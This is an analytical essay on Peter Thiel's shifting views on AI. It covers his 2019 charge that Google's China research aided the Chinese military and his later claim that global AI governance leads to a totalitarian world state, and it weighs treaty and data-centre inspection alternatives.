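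CNAS also notes that companies with foreign investors couldn't get the licences needed to take part fully in military-civil fusion. If so, a Google-owned lab would probably have been shut out of the programme Thiel thought would absorb its research.

### The better case for Thiel's worry

The Party can take technology even without a law authorizing it. Kania and Laskai accept that the state can force a company to hand over something the army badly wants. A 2017 intelligence law also lets the government demand information and technology in the name of national security, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, called such coercion "certainly feasible" but doubted that it could work on a large scale. Still, the army might want only a few things, and a company can't know in advance which ones.

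Ash Carter, a former defence secretary under Barack Obama, made a similar point on television on 18 July, when asked about Thiel's accusation. The Washington Times (2019) reports him saying that people who work in China don't know whether a project is for the military. Thiel quoted this in his op-ed, then offered the Party's constitution as confirmation. Carter's point was stronger without the constitution, because it depends only on uncertainty about where research ends up. Kania told IEEE Spectrum that there was "a real risk" of Google's work benefiting the Chinese military, partly by training Chinese engineers. She noted that Tsinghua and Fudan, two universities among Google's current and potential partners, were committed to military-civil fusion. But she said the same concern applied to many other companies and universities.

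Microsoft's much older lab in Beijing shows how this can happen. In 2015 four researchers there published ResNet, a method for building neural networks with many more layers, which made them far better at tasks such as recognising faces. MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019) reports that two of the four then joined Megvii, a Chinese company that the US government later blacklisted for its part in surveillance in Xinjiang, the region where China has imprisoned large numbers of Muslims. Nobody had to order Microsoft to share anything, because the method was public and the researchers were free to change jobs.

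Americans benefited too. The lead author went to Facebook, where Thiel was on the board, and DeepMind used the method in AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. It isn't clear that closing the lab earlier would have helped. MacroPolo suggests the researchers might have moved to America, but they might also have made the same discovery at a Chinese military lab that kept it secret.

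Civilian suppliers now do a good deal of AI work for the Chinese army. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded in 2023 and 2024. The organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned firms and established defence institutes. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Some civilian universities with no well-documented military ties also won contracts.

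This makes Thiel's worry more plausible than it was in 2019, but it doesn't support his claim about a mandate. These suppliers competed for the work, presumably because it paid, and CSET says it's unclear whether the fusion policy was responsible.

### Duty to the country, and Thiel's own interests

If Thiel was right about where the research would go, Google should be careful in China, but that wouldn't oblige it to help the Pentagon. Kara Frederick, an analyst who had worked in security at Facebook, told the Los Angeles Times that being able to resist what the government asks was "the most American thing I can think of". Thiel could reply that Google was free to refuse and still wrong to do so. He didn't propose forcing it to take the contract, although he did ask for the FBI and CIA to question its managers roughly, which comes close to intimidation.

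It is also odd to condemn China for joining its companies to its army while demanding that American companies work more closely with the American military. CNAS points out that Chinese experts regarded the United States as the country with the most military-civil fusion and were trying to copy it. The main difference is that an American company can say no, as Google did with Maven.

Thiel also had a financial interest in the argument. The op-ed first described him only as "an entrepreneur and investor". Gizmodo's *New York Times Publishes Anti-Google Rant* objected that this left out his seat on the board of Facebook, which together with Google controlled about 60% of the online advertising market. The description also left out Palantir, which had a lucrative Pentagon contract. The Times later added both to his biography. Gizmodo disclosed that it had its own reason to dislike Thiel, who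 had secretly paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted its former parent company.

Neither version of the biography mentioned Anduril, a defence start-up that Thiel's venture capital firm had backed. Anduril was already working on Project Maven, and Palantir later became one of the project's main contractors. So Thiel was criticising Google for giving up work that companies he had invested in were taking on. Readers needed to know this, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

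### Policy after 2019

American policy later moved toward Thiel's position. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. One reason was that it was hard to ensure that chips sold to a civilian buyer didn't reach the military, which is essentially Carter's argument applied to hardware. Kania found that China's leaders were especially concerned about American limits on semiconductors. But in 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling some less powerful AI chips to China.

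Companies also pulled back from China. Amazon closed its AI lab in Shanghai in July 2025, after seven years and more than 100 published papers. One of its scientists attributed the decision to tension between the United States and China, according to The Decoder's *AWS shuts its Shanghai AI lab as McKinsey bans generative AI projects*. These changes had many causes apart from anything Thiel had said, including China's military growth and the rapid progress of AI.

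After the Maven protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped both promises from its AI principles in February 2025. Explaining the new policy, Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and another Google executive wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Thiel had attacked Google in 2019 for talking about the good of the world instead of the good of the country, and the new policy included both aims.

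## How did Thiel come to treat global AI governance as the greater danger?

In 2018 Thiel complained that AI helped a few companies and governments gather power. By 2025 he was more afraid of the people who wanted to restrain it. He thought that global AI governance, meaning rules on AI that states agree on together, would lead to a world government or give China an advantage.

In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), a December interview, Thiel still complained about how far AI was concentrated in big companies. But if nothing else was going to produce growth, he said, "we would be out of our minds not to take it".

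### The Douthat interview

Thiel explained the new position to Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, in June 2025. He accepted that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI were real dangers, but he wanted people to fear a totalitarian world state as well. He called "one-world governance" the "default political solution" to all of these risks. For AI, he said, it would mean a world government that controlled every computer and logged every keystroke in case somebody was programming something dangerous. Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, treats the remark about one-world governance in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* as a clue to why Thiel began lecturing on the Antichrist.

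In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a false saviour who rules the world shortly before it ends. Thiel uses the name for a person or system that gains world power by promising safety from catastrophe. He told Douthat that older books on the subject never explained why everyone would submit to one man. His own explanation was that somebody who constantly talked about the end of the world could frighten people into giving up their freedom to prevent it. Thiel thought a modern Antichrist would be more like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg than the evil inventor people once imagined.

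He also thought worldwide control could arrive without a formal world state. He said much of the world defers to the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines and to the American nuclear regulator on reactors, so an American agency can in effect stop a technology everywhere.

Douthat suggested that Palantir's surveillance tools might be useful to the Antichrist, a worry much like the one Thiel had raised about AI in 2018. Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think he was doing the Antichrist's work.

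### The lectures

Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco that autumn. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) linked them to his concern that technology could enable authoritarian control. In the opening lecture, on 15 September, he mostly argued the reverse. He said that the Antichrist of this century "is a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to recordings described in an AFP report that SpaceDaily carried.

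Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that in the second lecture Thiel named Thunberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Yudkowsky founded MIRI, an AI safety institute that Thiel had once funded. Thiel said that the three "argue for world government to stop science".

Thiel's description is unfair to all three. Thunberg campaigns mainly against fossil fuels. Yudkowsky wants an international ban on building superhuman AI and would back it with air strikes on illegal data centres, but he doesn't want to stop the rest of science. Bostrom comes closest to the description. In a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he argued that if some invention let a small group destroy civilization, the only protection might be worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance.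 He was exploring a possibility, though, and he has also said it would be a tragedy if humanity never developed advanced AI.

Thiel told the San Francisco audience that parts of a world government already existed. His examples were tax treaties, sanctions and rules that make banks report on their customers, all of which had made it "quite difficult to hide one's money". Reason quotes him calling the United States both "ground zero of the one-world state" and ground zero of the resistance.

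Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026. *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him presenting technology regulation and global governance as signs of the end times, with humanity caught between a one-world state and Armageddon. When he repeated the series in Rome in March, Avvenire, the Italian bishops' newspaper, objected that his description of the Antichrist fitted "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress" (Fortune, 2026).

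### The pope and the Party

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to ChinaTechNews' *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo called for tighter international rules on AI and wanted the technology "disarmed". He also said that a small group of actors shouldn't be left in charge of it, which is close to what Thiel had said at Stanford.

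Thiel responded on 30 June at the Aspen Ideas Festival, on a panel with Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist known for his "end of history" thesis. He argued that if the pope restrained Americans and had little influence in China, then the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists". The audience laughed. Walters (2026) reported the same phrase in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*.

Two weeks later, the religious magazine First Things published an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe on the Antichrist and Pope Benedict XVI. In a long extract in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), they claim that Benedict privately believed he was living at the end of time. They suggest that he saw something of the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who had taught alongside Benedict and wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave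 the public its closest look yet*, says the essay treats this ambition as having the same structure as the Antichrist's promise of "peace and safety".

But Küng's project produced a declaration of shared moral principles, with no government or police to enforce it. Benedict is also an awkward ally for Thiel, because his 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* called for a "true world political authority" with the power to make states comply. That goes well beyond asking states to agree on rules for AI.

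On 24 September Thiel discussed Pope Leo again in a podcast with Mathias Döpfner, who runs the German publisher Axel Springer. *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him saying that the Chinese Communist Party wouldn't listen to the pope but that people in the United States might. Thiel said he was not calling the pope "an agent of the communists", only saying that he had acted as a "useful idiot" for them. Thiel had softened an accusation in the same way in 2019, when he accused Google of seemingly treasonous conduct and a few weeks later called the company naïve.

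He was harsher in Nashville, where he gave four more lectures on consecutive Mondays (Motycka, *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*). *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) draws on Politico's recordings of the talks on 28 September and 5 October. Thiel said that Barack Obama and the pope were using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular, and that the pope wanted to distract people from the Church's child abuse scandals. He doesn't seem to have offered evidence for this. The Vatican's interest in AI also predates Leo's papacy. Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI in December 2023.

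### Would global control need a world state?

Thiel has two objections to global AI governance, and he tends to move between them. One is about tyranny:

1. A dangerous AI built in one country could harm people in every other, so control has to cover the whole world.
2. Anybody with enough computing power could build one, so somebody has to watch what computers everywhere are doing.
3. Only an authority above all states could watch them and punish governments that refuse.
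4. An authority like that, with no rival left outside it, would be totalitarian.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, and the last is the hardest to dispute. People can flee a bad national government, and other countries can oppose it. Nobody could flee or oppose a world government that controlled every computer.

The argument is weakest on how much surveillance would be needed. The data centres that train the strongest models can use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide, and only a handful of companies can make the chips inside them. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, inspectors could count the chips at the largest data centres and check their power use without monitoring anyone's keystrokes.

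This reply depends on AI being centralized, as Thiel described it in 2018. If a few companies and governments control AI, supervising it requires supervising only them. Global control requires spying on everybody only if AI spreads to everybody. Thiel's argument about tyranny is therefore weaker the more accurately his slogan describes AI.

Thiel could answer that AI won't stay centralized. Training methods improve, so a model that needs a huge data centre today might need a small one in a few years, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. The limits would then have to become stricter and the inspections more intrusive. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have already proposed something like this in their 2025 book, where they suggested making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This is far from logging every keystroke, but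 it would bring inspectors into universities and small businesses.

States can also bind each other without creating an authority above them. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. Neither gave up its independence, and each could leave if the other cheated. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating and complaining that the treaty didn't bind China. Because its members can leave, such a treaty is less secure than a world government but also much less dangerous.

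Missiles are easier to count than computer programs, and arms treaties have worked less well where there is less to count. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. An AI treaty could probably work like the missile treaty as long as dangerous models needed enormous data centres, but it might end up more like the biological weapons ban if smaller facilities became enough.

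### Would China ignore the rules?

Thiel's other objection, the one he made in Aspen and to Döpfner, is about rivalry:

1. The Party won't limit China's AI because a pope or a foreign campaigner asks it to.
2. Americans might limit theirs.
3. AI matters to national power.
4. So a campaign for global rules slows only the West and helps the Party, whatever the campaigners intend.

Thiel is very likely right about the pope's influence in Beijing, but the Party could have its own reasons to limit AI. In the 2024 Rogan interview, Thiel had himself guessed that the Party feared losing control through AI and might slow it down. If so, China could agree to some rules out of self-interest.

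In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on the risks of advanced AI. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss those risks. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These events show that the Chinese government is willing to discuss limits and has accepted a narrow one, at least in words, but they don't show that it would accept inspectors.

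Thiel's argument is stronger against limits that Americans adopt alone. But a country that is ahead can slow down somewhat and stay ahead, so the harm depends on the size of its lead and how much it slows. Some leaders of the companies that would have to slow down support doing so. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow how fast models gain new abilities so that safety work could catch up, and Tuddenham reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. These executives presumably know how close their Chinese competitors are, and it is hard to cast them as Luddites who want to stop all science, though Thiel might suspect established companies of wanting rules that keep newcomers out.

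### Can Thiel hold both objections?

Thiel fears that global AI rules will work, but he is also sure that they won't, at least in China. These positions don't contradict each other, since he can argue that the world gets a tyranny if China obeys the rules and the West loses if China ignores them. But this dilemma holds only if both outcomes are bad and there is no alternative between them. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to inspect each other's largest data centres would be such an alternative, because it would bind China without putting anyone in charge of the world.

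The more confident Thiel is that the Chinese Communist Party will refuse to cooperate, the less reason he has to fear a single world state, because such a state would have to rule China too.

Thiel's argument would be more coherent if he extended his 2019 warning that a world made safe for trade was also safe for a "Chinese Communist One World State". He could say that Western governments would set up AI controls in good faith and the Chinese Communist Party would end up running them. That would make the pope a useful idiot and the world state a real danger. But Thiel doesn't seem to have explained how China would take over a system it had refused to join.

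### What Thiel carried over from 2018 and 2019

Thiel has himself connected some of his earlier and later views. In San Francisco he said that he had worked at PayPal on technology to escape the control of the world's powers, that this technology had been partly "co-opted", and that "new things needed to be built like Bitcoin and Tether". The quotations come from The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, a hostile commentary with long extracts from the transcripts. His remarks fit the libertarian half of the slogan, though Tether is an odd example because it can freeze its customers' tokens.

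Thiel has also continued to use China as a test. In 2018 he judged AI by whether the Chinese Communist Party liked it, and in 2026 he judged the pope's encyclical by whether it helped the Party. He still distrusts people who claim to speak for all of humanity. In 2019 he complained that Google talked about benefiting the whole world to avoid its duty to one country, and in 2026 he attacked Küng for wanting one ethic for everybody. Thiel doesn't appear to have linked those two complaints in public, and the resemblance may only reflect a general dislike of universalist language.

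Thiel does not seem to have used the slogan as a reason to oppose global rules. The claim that the slogan led to his opposition is an inference, and the dates count against it, because his fear of a world state is much older than the slogan. Farrow (2026), in *Corrupting the Katechon*, says that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel decades ago to the ideas of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party. Schmitt wrote about the katechon, a biblical name for whatever holds back the Antichrist. Thiel was using the idea before he spoke to Douthat. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* quotes him telling the economist Tyler Cowen about a force that "holds back the totalitarian one-world state". e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* traces his hostility to world government back at least twenty years.

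Two of Thiel's early essays, neither of which depends on any view about AI, support the idea that his concern about global governance has a longer history. *The Straussian Moment* (2007), his response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, discusses Carl Schmitt's warning that a world without political enemies would have only a false peace. In *The Optimistic Thought Experiment* (2008), he argued that investors had to bet on globalization turning out well, because nobody could collect on a bet that the world would end.

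The 2007 essay is also some evidence that Thiel has not always feared centralized surveillance. He dismissed the United Nations as a place for endless debate, and suggested that secret cooperation between intelligence agencies was a better way to achieve a peaceful world under American leadership. At that point he seems to have objected much more to a world order run by the United Nations than to one run by American intelligence agencies.

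Another influence was René Girard, the French thinker who taught at Stanford and became Thiel's mentor. Girard argued that people learn what to want by copying each other, so they end up fighting over the same things. He also wrote that the Antichrist would boast of bringing the peace and tolerance that Christianity had promised and failed to deliver. This closely resembles Thiel's picture of a tyrant who comes to power as a humanitarian. But Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* finds the supposed causal link between Girard and Thiel's right-wing politics unconvincing, and many of Girard's readers have not drawn Thiel's conclusions about regulation.

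### Why the regulators became the danger

The best explanation for Thiel's move from attacking AI to defending it is probably his belief that technology has stagnated. His old fear of world government doesn't explain the change. Since at least 2011 he has argued that progress outside computing slowed around 1970. He told The Spectator that people became frightened of nuclear weapons and, after a delay, began to regulate science in general. He also thinks a society without growth turns violent or authoritarian, because one person can gain only if another loses. Girard's theory implies a greater danger, since people who copy each other's desires will fight harder over a fixed supply.

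The meaning of "AI" had also changed. Thiel said in the same interview that around 2017 it had meant large databases and fairly simple machine learning, which he associated with China, and that in 2022 it came to mean language models that could hold a conversation. He could oppose AI without giving up much when it meant cameras and databases. Once it looked like the only technology still advancing quickly, stopping it would, on his theory, mean permanent stagnation. He still had doubts about its direction, and told another audience that a future in which only the next language models mattered would be "somewhat uncomfortably centralizing".

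A simpler explanation is financial self-interest. Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio", and his portfolio includes Palantir and holdings in AI companies. Thiel's complaint about tax treaties also fits, since he is a billionaire who would rather keep his money private. His interests may well affect which dangers he notices and how loudly he warns about them. They explain the slogan less well, because an early investor in DeepMind and OpenAI had little to gain from calling AI communist.
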